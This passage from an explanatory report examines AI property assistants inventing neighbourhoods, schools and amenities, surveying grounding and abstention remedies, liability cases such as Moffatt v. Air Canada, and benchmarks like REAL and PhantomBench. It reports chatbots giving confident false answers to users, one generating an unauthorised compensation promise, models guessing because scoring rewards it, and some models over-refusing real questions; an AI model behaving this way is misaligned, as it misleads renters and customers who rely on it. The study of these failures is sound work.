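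RentCafe makes the strongest promise. The company, which introduced its assistant Ren in 15 cities in April, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, writes that "Ren never makes up a property, a price or an amenity" and that every detail comes directly from trustworthy, up-to-date listings. Zumper's chief technology officer was more cautious, saying that the company designed its assistant Zoe to minimise hallucinations, according to SmarterArticles.

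RentCafe has some grounds for confidence. Most of its listings come from management companies that use software from Yardi, its owner, and rents and availability update automatically, according to RentCafe's help pages. Individual landlords cannot post listings. This should keep many fake homes and old prices out of the listings Ren reads. Prices are also easy to check, because a program can compare each figure in an answer with the listing before the renter sees it. RentCafe does not say whether Ren does this, and it offers no test results with the promise.

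RentCafe mostly promises that Ren's answers will be faithful to the listing. The company says that when Ren gives a rent or says that a building allows pets, the information "matches what you see on the listing page itself". If a manager made a mistake in the listing, Ren's answer would repeat it.

Besides stale records, SmarterArticles describes two ways grounding can fail renters. The model may read too much into a listing, so that "street parking available" becomes "parking included". Or the listing may not contain the answer, as when a renter asks whether the area is quiet at night. RentCafe's promise never to invent an amenity rules out the parking error if the company can enforce it, but its wording doesn't cover the question about noise.

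The two remedies overlap when the answer is missing. Kalai and colleagues accept that search reduces hallucination but note that ordinary scoring still rewards a guess whenever the search finds nothing certain. Nguyen and colleagues tested this situation with one question set that supplies a passage lacking the answer and another that removes a document needed to work it out. Their small models leaned towards answering a substantial share of these questions too, so giving a model records does not by itself teach it to notice what is missing from them.

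Customers also supply place names themselves. RentCafe invites renters to describe what is nearby, such as "near Union Square" or "close to campus", instead of guessing a postal code. If a search finds no homes, Ren suggests changes such as a higher budget or a neighbouring district. Those suggestions are sensible when the district the renter named is real, but a renter who asked for the nonexistent Millbrook Quarter might be shown real flats and still believe the district exists.

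### What the remedies reach

| Cause | Abstention | Grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring rewards guessing | Removes the reward, if developers penalise wrong answers | Leaves the habit in place but gives it fewer openings |
| Training text barely mentions the place | Replaces a wrong guess with "I don't know", but supplies no fact | Supplies the fact if the records contain it |
| An unfamiliar name passes as familiar | Weak if the decision to abstain depends on the same faulty recognition | Strong if software looks the name up |
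| The question takes a fictional place for granted | Helps if training includes such questions | Helps if the records include a list of real places |

The technical view is strongest for facts about the home itself. The portal has records of rents and floor areas that software can check, and a missing entry is easy to detect. The remaining errors in these facts come mainly from outdated or mistaken records, an old problem in property that has little to do with language models.

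This view is weaker for facts about a property's surroundings. Listings rarely cover all of a city's districts, schools and parks, so an assistant grounded only in listings must rely on its training for the names that training covers worst. Abstention is meant to handle these cases, but it depends on the model acting on its own signs of ignorance. Nguyen and colleagues found, as did Brzezinka, that smaller models can have such signs and answer anyway. Grounding and abstention therefore tend to fail on the same questions.

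Existing technology could close the gap. A deployer could connect the assistant to map data and school directories, have ordinary software look up every place name in the question and the draft answer, and withhold any name it can't find. Registers are incomplete, so the assistant would sometimes have to tell a renter that it could not confirm a real district. Trials are needed to show whether such systems work as well as their designers hope.

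Companies also have a commercial reason to leave the gap open. Every "I can't confirm that" makes an assistant look less like the trusted adviser in the advertisements, and a renter may prefer a rival that answers. Nguyen and colleagues eased this trade-off with a small program that read the relevant signals inside their models. It improved decisions about when to answer by 12.2 percentage points and reduced needless abstentions. A portal that rents its model from another company usually can't see those signals, but it can decide what the assistant may talk about. If it lets an assistant that has only listings describe neighbourhoods, the resulting inventions are partly due to that decision, however well researchers understand their causes.

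## The view that professional duties and consumer law already cover it

Estate agents' regulators and trade bodies mostly hold that a portal that lets its assistant guess about neighbourhoods has made a business decision, and that existing law covers the consequences. A false statement that leads someone to rent or buy a home is a misrepresentation, and it makes no difference to the person misled whether an agent, a brochure or a program produced it. If they are right, nobody needs to decide whether an invented park is a safety failure, or wait for developers to fix it, because the people who deal in property already have to get their facts right.

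### Rules for licensed agents

*Artificial Intelligence in California Real Estate*, a California Department of Real Estate advisory dated 17 March 2026, applies this reasoning. Brokers in California must already supervise the people who work under their licence, and the department extends that duty to the tools those people use, including AI software. An agent who drafts an advertisement with AI must "independently verify factual claims", such as those about a property's features, price and availability. If the software gets something wrong, the agent and the supervising broker are responsible, "not the technology provider". Agents who don't check can be disciplined for negligence or substantial misrepresentation, and their brokers for poor supervision.

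The advisory fits advertisements better than live assistants. The department wants a licensee to review and approve AI output before anyone relies on it in a transaction or a message to a consumer. An agent can do that with a draft description, but not with software that answers renters immediately. The department lists chatbots that handle enquiries among the common uses of AI, but doesn't explain how a broker could approve their replies in time. It also warns that using AI for work reserved to licensees may amount to giving that work to an unlicensed assistant, which is illegal. If answering a renter's question counts as licensed work, an unsupervised leasing assistant could break the law even when all its answers are true.

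New Zealand's regulator took the same approach earlier. The Real Estate Authority's *Generative AI Guidance for Real Estate Licensees* (2024) warns that an AI tool's error "will not be a defence" to a breach of an agent's obligations. These obligations include the duty of skill, care, competence and diligence under rule 5.1 of the agents' code of conduct, and the Fair Trading Act's ban on false and misleading statements. At a minimum, agents must fact-check what the tools produce. Agencies and supervisors may also be held responsible for their staff's mistakes.

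Queensland's rules apply particularly well to invented places. Persijn (2026) explains in *How real estate AI can help you prospect*, an article for the state's real estate institute, that an agent breaks the law by making a statement that would reasonably lead someone to believe in "a state of affairs that does not in fact exist". A statement also counts as misleading if the agent had no reasonable grounds for making it, and the agent has to prove those grounds existed. An agent who mentioned a school only because ChatGPT had mentioned it would probably struggle to prove reasonable grounds.

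Australia's national consumer law also bans misleading conduct in business, even if it is unintentional. It applies in New South Wales, where LJ Hooker advertised the house in Farley. That state's Property and Stock Agents Act 2002 also makes it an offence for an agent to draw someone into a contract with a false statement, even if the agent believed it. In the UK, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 bars traders from giving consumers false information that is likely to change their decisions. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking that rule, without going to court first.

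In the United States, the National Association of Realtors, a trade body, forbids its members to exaggerate, misrepresent or conceal important facts. In its AI guidance, it also warns that the tools are not fully accurate and says agents must supervise them, according to *AI 生成房源描述潛藏法律風險 美房仲業者面臨責任釐清挑戰* (2026), an article in the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 on the legal risks of AI-written listings. The rule against misrepresentation binds only members, but state law and ordinary fraud law require other agents to be honest too.

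Most of these rules work through discipline, fines or prosecution, so a tenant who wants her money back usually has to bring her own claim. The best-known claim over a chatbot's answer was about an air fare rather than a property.

### What Moffatt had to prove

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt flew at full fare and then applied for a refund. The airline refused because its policy excluded completed trips. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy.

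The discount was real, but the chatbot gave a false detail about how to claim it, which is an attribute error rather than an invented entity. The tribunal treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation, in which somebody loses money by relying on a false or misleading statement made without reasonable care. A claimant has to prove five things.

| What the claimant must prove | What the tribunal found |
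|---|---|
| The other side owed a duty of care | Air Canada owed one because it was providing a service to a consumer |
| The statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading | The chatbot's answer contradicted the airline's policy page |
| The other side was negligent | Air Canada did not take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate |
| The claimant reasonably relied on the statement | Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the website was right and another wrong |
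| The reliance caused a loss | Moffatt would not have flown at short notice for the full fare |

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was simply part of the airline's website. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one page of a website against another. It ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages. (Two slips of addition in the decision cost Moffatt a further 20 dollars.)

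The ruling is a useful model for property claims, but other judges don't have to follow it. Business Law Today, an American Bar Association publication, notes that it is not a court decision. The legal scholar Steve Hedley (2024) called the ruling low-level and "only rather superficially analyzed" in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to other lawyers. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the ruling as an incremental step from older law on automated tools that companies programmed in advance.

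Air Canada also made the case easy to decide. It didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, and on accuracy it argued that Moffatt could have found the right policy elsewhere on the site. A deployer with records of regular testing would have a better argument that it had taken reasonable care. The airline also cited contract terms but never supplied them, so the tribunal did not decide whether such terms could have protected it. Kelvin Low, replying to Hedley, asked whether they would be enforceable against a consumer.

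### Later rulings on general chatbots and AI search

In a Chinese case of December 2025, a man sued over a chatbot's false information about a university campus and lost. He had used a general chatbot to look up the university, and it repeated the false information when he objected. It then generated a promise to pay him 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) if the information was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court, where he claimed 9,999 yuan.

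Reports disagree about what the chatbot got wrong. Sixth Tone reported that it fabricated a campus, which would be an invented entity. Li (2026) reported in *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay* that it gave the wrong location for a main campus, which would be an attribute error. The difference is hard to resolve because the court had not published its full judgment when lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons analysed the case in CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026).

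The court held that the promise of compensation did not bind the company, because an AI system has no legal standing and the chatbot had not been expressing the company's intentions. It also classed the chatbot as a service, not a product, so the user had to show that the company was at fault. He could not, because the company had displayed prominent warnings that answers might be inaccurate and had used the industry's usual methods to improve accuracy. The court did not expect a general chatbot's operator to check every answer on every subject.

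The case has limited relevance to tenants for two reasons. The court stressed that the man had suffered no actual harm, while a tenant who has paid to leave a flat could show a loss. The court also expected more of AI services in specialised fields such as healthcare and counselling. It did not list housing as an example, but an assistant that answers questions only about homes is at least easier to check than one that answers questions about everything.

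The Munich Regional Court in Germany was much stricter in May 2026, when it granted an interim injunction over Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that a summary had wrongly described a publisher as running subscription scams. The court treated the summaries as Google's own statements. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* gives the reasons: the summaries had their own wording, they contained claims found in no source, and the people harmed would otherwise have no remedy. Google faces fines of up to €250,000 per violation if it repeats the claims. Google said it would appeal, according to Security Management.

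The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reported that the court rejected Google's argument that users should check the summaries for themselves. The ruling may encourage tenants, but the claim came from companies that Google had described falsely, not from misled users seeking compensation. A real school that an AI summary called a scam could bring a similar case, but if the summary invented the school, only the people who believed in it would be left to sue.

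### An invented school and a signed lease

Suppose a mother asks a portal's assistant whether Alder Court is a good place for a child starting school. The assistant replies that Alder Park Primary School is two minutes' walk away. No such school exists, and the nearest school is forty minutes away. She signs a twelve-month lease at $2,300 a month, finds out in her first week, and leaves. She loses $5,500: two months' rent ($4,600) to end the lease and $900 for the second move.

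The portal published the false statement, which puts it closest to Air Canada's position. But Moffatt was buying a flight from the airline, whereas the tenant is renting from a landlord and probably pays the portal nothing. The portal could therefore argue that it owed her no duty of care. She could reply that it makes its money by bringing renters to landlords and invites them to trust its advice. SmarterArticles sensibly argues that a filter which returns a listing is a tool, while an adviser that tells someone a flat is right for her "is making a representation". A court might well agree, but *Moffatt* does not settle the point.

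The landlord has a contract with her but never mentioned a school. But if the answer had come from a leasing assistant on the landlord's own website, the reasoning in *Moffatt* would apply almost directly. A licensed agent who let the flat would be answerable for repeating the claim, but probably not for a conversation the agent never saw on a portal someone else ran.

The developer of the underlying model is the hardest party for the tenant to claim against, because she had no dealings with it and it did not choose to offer its model as a guide to neighbourhoods. Most AI vendors decline responsibility for what their models produce, according to 商傳媒. If the portal had to compensate her, it might try to recover the money from the developer, but whether it could would depend largely on their contract.

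Assuming the portal owed her a duty, she can easily prove from the official list of schools that the statement was false, if she kept a copy of the conversation, as Moffatt did with a screenshot. Proving negligence is harder because the company holds the evidence. She would want to know which records the assistant could read and whether any software checked school names before it replied. If the assistant had only listings and the portal still let it discuss schools, she has a good argument. The portal would reply that the assistant's answers were grounded in records, which could help its defence. Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG includes retrieval from records among the safeguards that Chinese providers have successfully used to defend themselves. But if the listings contain no information about schools, grounding answers in them is weak evidence that the portal took care over what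 the assistant said about schools.

The portal's best defence is probably that she should have checked. Moffatt only had to trust one part of a company's website over another, whereas a parent choosing a home for its school might be expected to ring the school before signing, which would have exposed the invention. But a portal that advertises its assistant as a trusted adviser can't easily fault her for trusting it. RentCafe's promise not to invent amenities would help a tenant misled about a gym more than one misled about a school, since a school down the road is not obviously an amenity of the building.

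The tenant's loss is also harder to calculate than Moffatt's. The tribunal noted that courts usually award the difference between the price paid and the market value. For Moffatt, that was simply the difference between the full fare he paid and the reduced fare he should have paid. But the landlord set the tenant's rent without knowing about the false statement, so $2,300 may be what the flat is worth without a school nearby, in which case she has lost nothing on that measure. She would have to rely on the broader principle that damages should put her where she would have been without the false statement, and then prove that she would not have signed. A message in which she asked about schools first would be valuable evidence.

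### What a disclaimer changes

Many assistants carry a notice that AI can make mistakes. The notice mostly affects whether the tenant was reasonable to rely on the statement about the school, and perhaps whether the portal took enough care, but the statement is still false.

Courts have given such warnings different weight. In Hangzhou, prominent notices on the welcome page, in the user agreement and beside the conversation helped the company win. In Munich, telling users to check for themselves did not protect Google. Australian courts look at the overall impression a business creates, so small print might do little to offset a confident answer and a large advertisement. Warnings are little help to a licensed agent in California or New Zealand, because regulators there require the agent to check the facts, and warning the customer doesn't meet that requirement.

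A specific warning should give a portal a better legal defence than a general notice that applies to every sentence, true or false. If the assistant had told the mother that it had no school data and linked to the official directory, she could hardly claim to have relied on it for school information. Developers recommend this kind of abstention for technical reasons.

### Where the rules run out

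The argument from professional duty is weakest when no professional is involved. JoAnne Kim chose Ardmore from ChatGPT's suggestions before she spoke to any property manager. If one of those suggestions had been fictional, there would have been no broker for a regulator to discipline. Her claim would have been against OpenAI, and the closest ruling on a user misled by a general chatbot is the Hangzhou case, which the chatbot's company won.

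Governments can also challenge what developers promise about their models. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 under the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. One of the state's allegations is that ChatGPT is prone to dangerous errors which the company "has actively downplayed" (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). On 28 September the state asked the court for a temporary order that would, among other things, stop OpenAI misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, reliability and accuracy (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). OpenAI replied that it wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*).

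The case is mainly about children, violence and self-harm, so a victory for Florida might do little for renters. But a state could use the same approach to sue a property portal that promises its assistant never makes things up. Because the suit would be about the company's claims of accuracy, the state wouldn't need to find a tenant who lost money on a particular answer. However, the company could comply with an order about advertising by changing its claims, without making the assistant any more accurate.

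The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and, unlike the court in Hangzhou, treats software as a product. A person harmed by a defective product does not have to prove negligence. However, the directive compensates for death, injury, damaged property and destroyed data, and purely financial loss does not trigger liability. Damaged property means something like a burnt kitchen, so a flat in the wrong place would not count. The mother who lost $5,500 on her lease would have to rely on national contract, negligence or consumer law.

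Many losses are also too small to be worth a claim. Moffatt represented themselves, waited 15 months from the flights to the decision, and paid $125 in tribunal fees, which the airline had to reimburse. Few people would do that over a wasted viewing or a few weeks of bus fares. If an invention costs each of a thousand renters $50, they lose $50,000 in total, but probably none of them will sue. Regulators exist partly for such cases, but they have to hear about the error first, and a conversation with an assistant, unlike an advertisement, may be visible only to the renter and the company.

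California's Assembly Bill 723, in force since 1 January 2026, requires agents to disclose digitally altered images in property advertising and to provide the originals. The law's sponsor, Gail Pellerin, acted after her former chief of staff drove an hour to see a house and found that the kitchen in the photograph did not exist, according to The Real Deal's *New California law bans undisclosed alterations to home listing photos*. The rule covers changes to views through windows and to neighbouring properties, so an agent who edits a park into the view must label the picture. The agent has no equivalent duty to label an AI-written sentence about the same park, although the general ban on misrepresentation still applies.

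A buyer can compare an altered photograph with the original, but a description written by AI has no original, so somebody has to look up each claim. Extending the law on altered photographs to text would be awkward for the same reason, and a renter could not tell from a "written with AI" label which of the schools in a listing were real.

Even the easier rule is weakly enforced. AB 723 sets no fixed penalty, and an official at the Department of Real Estate told reporters that discipline could range from the loss of a licence to "a slap on the wrist". In June, Delozier (2026) reported in *Most AI-altered listings go undisclosed, California law bans it* that more than 90% of altered listing images carried no visible disclosure on the picture or in the surrounding text.

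## How often models go along with fictional names

REAL, Zhu and Han's Beijing benchmark of July 2025, appears to be the only published test built around fictional property names. Of its 5,316 questions, 4,302 are multiple-choice questions about property, such as which of four housing estates has a primary school within 1,000 metres. The other 1,014 test how a model responds when a customer mentions a place that may not exist.

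### How the fictional names got into the questions

Zhu and Han collected questions that people had asked online about where to live and used a language model to reword them as questions to an agent. They made up some Beijing-sounding names by hand and generated others by showing a language model real names and asking for at least 20 imitations at a time.

Zhu and Han used five prompts to generate estate names. One left the style open. The others asked for a name that began with a well-known developer's name, a plain name like that of an estate from the last century, a name containing a real street or town, or the name of an employer's staff dormitory. Each prompt told the model not to repeat a real name and to check again before answering. Language models are bad at this kind of check, so Zhu and Han also removed any name that was identical or too similar to a real one, and annotators inspected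 the finished questions.

A brokerage like Beike should have a good register of Beijing's estates. Zhu and Han don't name the lists they used for hospitals, roads and stations, and a few of the supposedly fictional names in those categories could belong to real places.

| Type of name | Questions | Fictional example | What the customer wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing estate | 396 | Poly Yujing Residence | An assessment of the estate |
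| Area | 220 | Ruiguangmen | A two-bedroom flat with an easy commute to a job there |
| Surrounding facility | 180 | Tongzhou branch of Jiande Hospital | A home near the hospital for a family with a commuter to Chaoyang |
| Road or transport | 218 | Baihumen subway station | A flat to rent for up to 4,000 yuan, within 40 minutes of the station |

Only the first customer asks about the fictional place itself. The others mention it while asking for something else, as real customers often do.

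Zhu and Han replaced a real name in each customer's question with a fictional one, and also tested the original question to detect models that reject everything. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), a later study of when models decline to answer, uses a stricter version of this design. It replaces the real name with one of the same type from a fictional universe and changes nothing else in the question, so any difference between the two answers should come from the name.

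The counts in the table appear to include both halves of the questions, those with real names and those with fictional ones. All four counts are even, and Zhu and Han describe every category as a mixture of real and fictional names, so each model probably received 507 questions with a fictional name.

### How Zhu and Han graded the answers

The instructions told each model that it was a professional estate agent in Beijing who knew only about Beijing property, and asked it to answer the customer. They didn't mention checking names or admitting ignorance. Zhu and Han did not describe giving the models any records or search tool.

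Zhu and Han then used GPT-4 as a judge model, a language model that grades another model's answers. They gave it each answer with a one-line premise, such as "Poly Yujing Residence" does not exist in Beijing, and asked whether the answer followed from the premise, contradicted it or did neither. An answer describing the estate's gardens contradicts the premise and counts as a hallucination. When the name is real, the premise is that the place exists, so an answer denying that it exists counts as a hallucination.

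The rate for each category is a simple fraction:

> hallucination rate = number of answers with a hallucination / number of questions

Zhu and Han then averaged the results over the four categories. They didn't publish results for each category, so readers can't tell whether the models accepted fictional subway stations more often than fictional estates.

The paper doesn't explain what happened to answers that the judge called neutral. It describes the test as a search for conflict, which suggests that these answers passed, and this could affect the rate. If a customer asks for a flat convenient for Ruiguangmen, a model might list estates elsewhere in Beijing without mentioning Ruiguangmen. That answer doesn't quite contradict the premise, but it leaves the customer believing that the agent knows where Ruiguangmen is.

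To check GPT-4's grading, Zhu and Han had human annotators grade the answers that five models gave to 300 questions, 1,500 answers in all. GPT-4 disagreed with the annotators on 33 of them. Agreement ranged from 95.33% for Yi-1.5's answers to 99.00% for Qwen2.5's. It was 98.67% for GPT-4o's, so there is no sign that GPT-4 graded a related model more leniently.

The overall agreement slightly overstates how reliable the judge is on fictional names, because answers to questions with real names are easy to grade and almost never contain the error being measured. If the sample was half real names and all 14 disagreements over Yi-1.5 came from the fictional half, the judge would have been wrong about 9% of those answers. Acceptance rates of 60% or more would still be high after correcting for an error that large.

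### Results for models of 2023 and 2024

The 11 models were released between September 2023 and September 2024, except for two Beike models with no stated release date. The results are out of date, but they were bad enough to report in full.

| Model | Fictional names accepted (%) | Real names denied (%) | Published total (%) | Property questions right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beike internal model V1 | 60.91 | 0.61 | 30.76 | 66.49 |
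| Beike internal model V2 | 69.17 | 0.66 | 34.91 | 71.73 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 71.96 | 1.52 | 36.74 | 42.50 |
| Qwen2 72B | 72.72 | 0.23 | 36.47 | 48.62 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 81.93 | 0.00 | 40.96 | 50.45 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 81.94 | 1.70 | 41.82 | 48.25 |
| Baichuan2 13B | 84.24 | 1.55 | 42.90 | 36.60 |
| Yi-1.5 34B | 84.74 | 5.58 | 45.16 | 40.07 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 86.40 | 0.36 | 43.38 | 50.64 |
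| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 86.72 | 0.36 | 43.54 | 35.77 |
| GLM-4 9B | 93.00 | 1.60 | 47.30 | 38.98 |

Every model accepted most of the fictional names. By comparison, the models rarely denied a real place, and the August version of GPT-4o never did.

The published total is the average of the error rates for fictional and real names, so it doesn't show how much they differ. GPT-4o's total of 40.96%, for example, combines 81.93% for fictional names with 0.00% for real ones. A model that treated every name as real would score 50%, and so would one that treated every name as fictional. The total also depends on the testers' choice to use equal numbers of fictional and real names, and real customers presumably mention fictional places much less often.

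Newer models in this group did not reliably do better. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 accepted fictional names about nine percentage points more often than Qwen2, which came out three months earlier. OpenAI's GPT-4o improved slightly between May and August but remained worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo. With about 507 questions, small gaps in the table mean little, so GPT-4o's August version and Qwen2.5 are effectively tied.

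### Beike's two models

Beike trained its own models for property work and had the data to do it well. They accepted fewer fictional names than the other nine models. The second version answered more property questions correctly than the first (71.73% against 66.49%), but it also accepted more fictional names (69.17% against 60.91%). The increase amounts to roughly 40 of the 507 fictional places, which is a bigger difference than chance would usually produce.

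The second model did better than the first only on questions that test memory of an estate's features and surroundings, where it scored 78.22% against 65.32%. It scored lower on matching estates to descriptions or customers' needs (67.73% against 75.73%) and about one point lower on predicting what a customer would buy. Six of the ten categories test memory, so it counts most in the overall average. If the three topics counted equally, the second model would lead by only 1.3 points.

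So the second model had learned more about Beijing's estates, but this didn't help it detect when it had no information about an estate. Learning thousands of estate names may even have made matters worse by making the model more likely to treat new names as familiar. Zhu and Han offer no explanation, and comparing the two models can't establish one because they may differ in several other ways. Still, the result gives property portals a reason to doubt that training a model on their listings will solve the problem.

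### What REAL leaves out

REAL tests names that the customer supplies, so it can miss names that the model introduces. If a customer asks about an estate that exists and the model places it beside an invented park, the answer passes because it treats the estate as real.

Wrong details about real places also don't count as errors in the second column, so its near-zero rates mean only that models seldom deny those places. The August version of GPT-4o has a perfect 0.00% for real names, yet it answered only 45.26% of the memory questions about real estates correctly, where random guessing would get 25%.

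Zhu and Han removed names that were too close to real ones, which made the test cleaner but less realistic. Customers probably get an estate's name slightly wrong more often than they ask about one that never existed. When a customer gets a name slightly wrong, a good agent would ask whether she meant the estate with the similar name.

REAL covers only Beijing, and Zhu and Han list other cities as future work. A model might do better in a city that appears more often in its training text, or worse in a small town.

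### One model, two very different rates

Bang and colleagues tested the same August 2024 version of GPT-4o in HalluLens, and it accepted 42.31% of fictional names, about half its rate in REAL. This figure is also a midpoint, here between the model's rates on two sets of names made in different ways.

The first set contains 8,000 names of fictional animals, plants, bacteria and medicines. Bang and colleagues made the names by swapping words between real ones, which produced names such as "Penapis lusitanica", and checked them against databases of species and drugs. GPT-4o accepted 65.89% of them.

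The second set contains 1,950 fictional businesses, events and products, including restaurants and cafés in real cities. Language models often recognise names they made up themselves, so Bang and colleagues had two models propose names and a third combine them, then rotated the roles. They kept only names that a web search did not find. GPT-4o accepted 18.74% of this set.

Other models showed the same gap. Claude 3 Sonnet accepted 60.49% of the fictional species and medicines and 13.40% of the fictional businesses, events and products. Across all 13 models, the average acceptance rate for the two sets ranged from 6.88% for Llama 3.1 405B to 86.36% for Mistral 7B.

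GPT-4o accepted the fictional housing estates and other Beijing names in REAL more than four times as often as the fictional businesses, events and products in HalluLens, even though a fictional café seems a closer match for a fictional estate than a fictional bacterium does. Several differences between the tests could explain this. REAL is in Chinese, and its instructions cast the model as a professional with local knowledge, who might be expected to know the estate. Many of REAL's customers also mention the place in passing, while HalluLens asks for a description of it directly. Because the tests differ in all these ways at once, comparing them can't show which difference matters. The results do show that a model has no single rate of accepting fictional names, and that a low rate for cafés is weak evidence of a low rate for estates.

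A low rate can also come from a general tendency to refuse. Llama 3.1 8B accepted only 13.18% of the fictional things in HalluLens, but it also declined 83.09% of short questions about real facts. *Lost in Diffusion* (2026) ran the fictional-name test on two newer small models and found a possible sign of the same tendency in one of them. LLaDA2.0-mini, which writes by refining a whole passage in steps rather than adding one word at a time, accepted 39.25%, while Ling-mini-2.0, a conventional model, accepted 80.20%. But 564 of LLaDA2.0-mini's 1,215 refusals contained the phrase "As of now, there is no...", and another 297 used a second stock phrase. Its lower rate might reflect a better ability to detect gaps in its knowledge, or just a stronger tendency to refuse, learned in training.

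### Tests of newer models

There are no current results for fictional property names. HabitatAgent (Yang et al., 2026) cites REAL, but nobody appears to have published a rerun of it on newer models. The best available evidence comes from tests that use other kinds of names, false claims about real neighbourhoods, or questions about real facts.

The largest test of made-up names is *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026). Jung and Gonen built 62,411 fictional terms and names, such as the "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival", by recombining parts of real ones. They discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Most of the names are of events, and very few are of places. Jung and Gonen asked models about each one in several ways and counted any answer other than an abstention as a hallucination. The table gives the rates for names but not for technical terms.

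| Model | "Does X exist?" (%) | "What does X refer to?" (%) | "When...?" (%) | "Where...?" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.42 | 31.67 | 37.75 | 40.34 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8.67 | 18.91 | 10.83 | 21.58 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9.00 | 30.84 | 14.33 | 27.66 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | 3.93 | 57.70 | 37.97 | 67.53 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.50 | 85.99 | 77.33 | 85.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.41 | 7.92 | 1.33 | 3.67 |

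The wording of the question makes a large difference. Most of these models were usually right when asked directly whether something exists. GPT-OSS accepted only 4% of the fictional names when asked that, but two thirds when asked where the thing took place. Customers rarely ask whether a place exists. A deployer's software could ask the model this first, without showing the customer, although Gemini 3.6 Flash would still have accepted 9% of the names.

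Google's models have improved since Gemini 2.5 Flash, but Gemini 3.6 Flash did worse than Gemini 3.5 Flash on all four questions. Larger models weren't always better either. Among Alibaba's Qwen 3 models, the 14-billion-parameter model accepted 16.08% of names in the "where" questions, and the 32-billion-parameter model accepted 43.09%. Google has since released Gemini 4, which Jung and Gonen did not test.

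A model can correctly reject a fictional name and still give false information in the same answer. Jung and Gonen read 64 answers that their judge model had counted as abstentions and found that 11 contained false information about something else. Asked about a fictional "Delta Air train crash", one model correctly replied that there was no well-known event of that name, but then described a train derailment that had supposedly grounded a Delta plane in 2017. Similarly, an assistant could tell the renter that there is no Millbrook Quarter but recommend another district that doesn't exist either, and the answer would pass under REAL's grading.

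Jung and Gonen also found that models that often abstained on fictional names tended to abstain on rare real ones, with a correlation of 0.78 across 64 combinations of model, question type and set of names. The correlation was only 0.31 for common names. The three most cautious models they tested also declined more questions about well-known things.

The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports Fan and colleagues' finding that models tended to abstain when asked about completely fabricated things but hallucinated far more often about obscure real ones, such as works in local galleries. They attribute this to a model having seen just enough about an obscure subject to start answering. The finding is compatible with Jung and Gonen's correlation, which shows that caution about the two kinds of name goes together but not that models are equally cautious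 about both. If it holds for property, a real but little-known estate is a more dangerous subject than a fictional one, and a test that uses only fictional names would make an assistant look safer than it is.

Web search should help with purely fictional names, because a search that finds nothing is a strong hint that the name is made up. Jung and Gonen noticed that the consumer versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude often abstained after searching, but did not measure the rate.

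The recent test closest to property used real neighbourhoods. In *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs*, Perez (2026) gave models a written brief about places in Chicago, Paris and Hanoi and included a question with a false premise, for example that there were supermarkets nearby or that a district was calm and spacious. In Chicago, Qwen3 and Gemma 4 did not accept the premise and had hallucination rates of at most 2.1%, while Gemma 3 and the Llama models accepted it and had rates of 9% to 16%. In Paris, all of Llama 3.1 8B's hallucinations were in answers to one question.

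These are errors about the attributes of real places, so the rates can't be used as estimates for fictional names. But they suggest that much of what models get wrong about a neighbourhood starts with something the customer has said. Perez also found that the same mistake counted as a hallucination if the model had to bring in the false claim from outside the brief, but as a misreading if the model could argue for the claim from data in the brief. Almost every model could therefore fail a trap while the hallucination rate stayed near zero.

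Most published figures for the strongest current models concern real facts. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that penalises wrong answers but not abstentions. The testing firm behind it now publishes results for new models in *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026). The benchmark's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest rate, 4%, so when they did not give the right answer, they almost always abstained or gave a partial one.

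Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest overall score and a very different pattern. It got 79% of the questions right and had a net score of 67, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. That implies it got about 12% wrong, with the other 9% unanswered or partly right, so when it didn't give a fully right answer, it gave a wrong one more than half the time. A property website choosing between these models would have to decide whether it preferred more answers or fewer wrong ones. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest hallucination rate, 8%, but it is a tiny model that presumably knows very little and so often declines to answer.

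Developers don't always make new models abstain more. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reported that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor when answering factual questions without web access. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was about the same.

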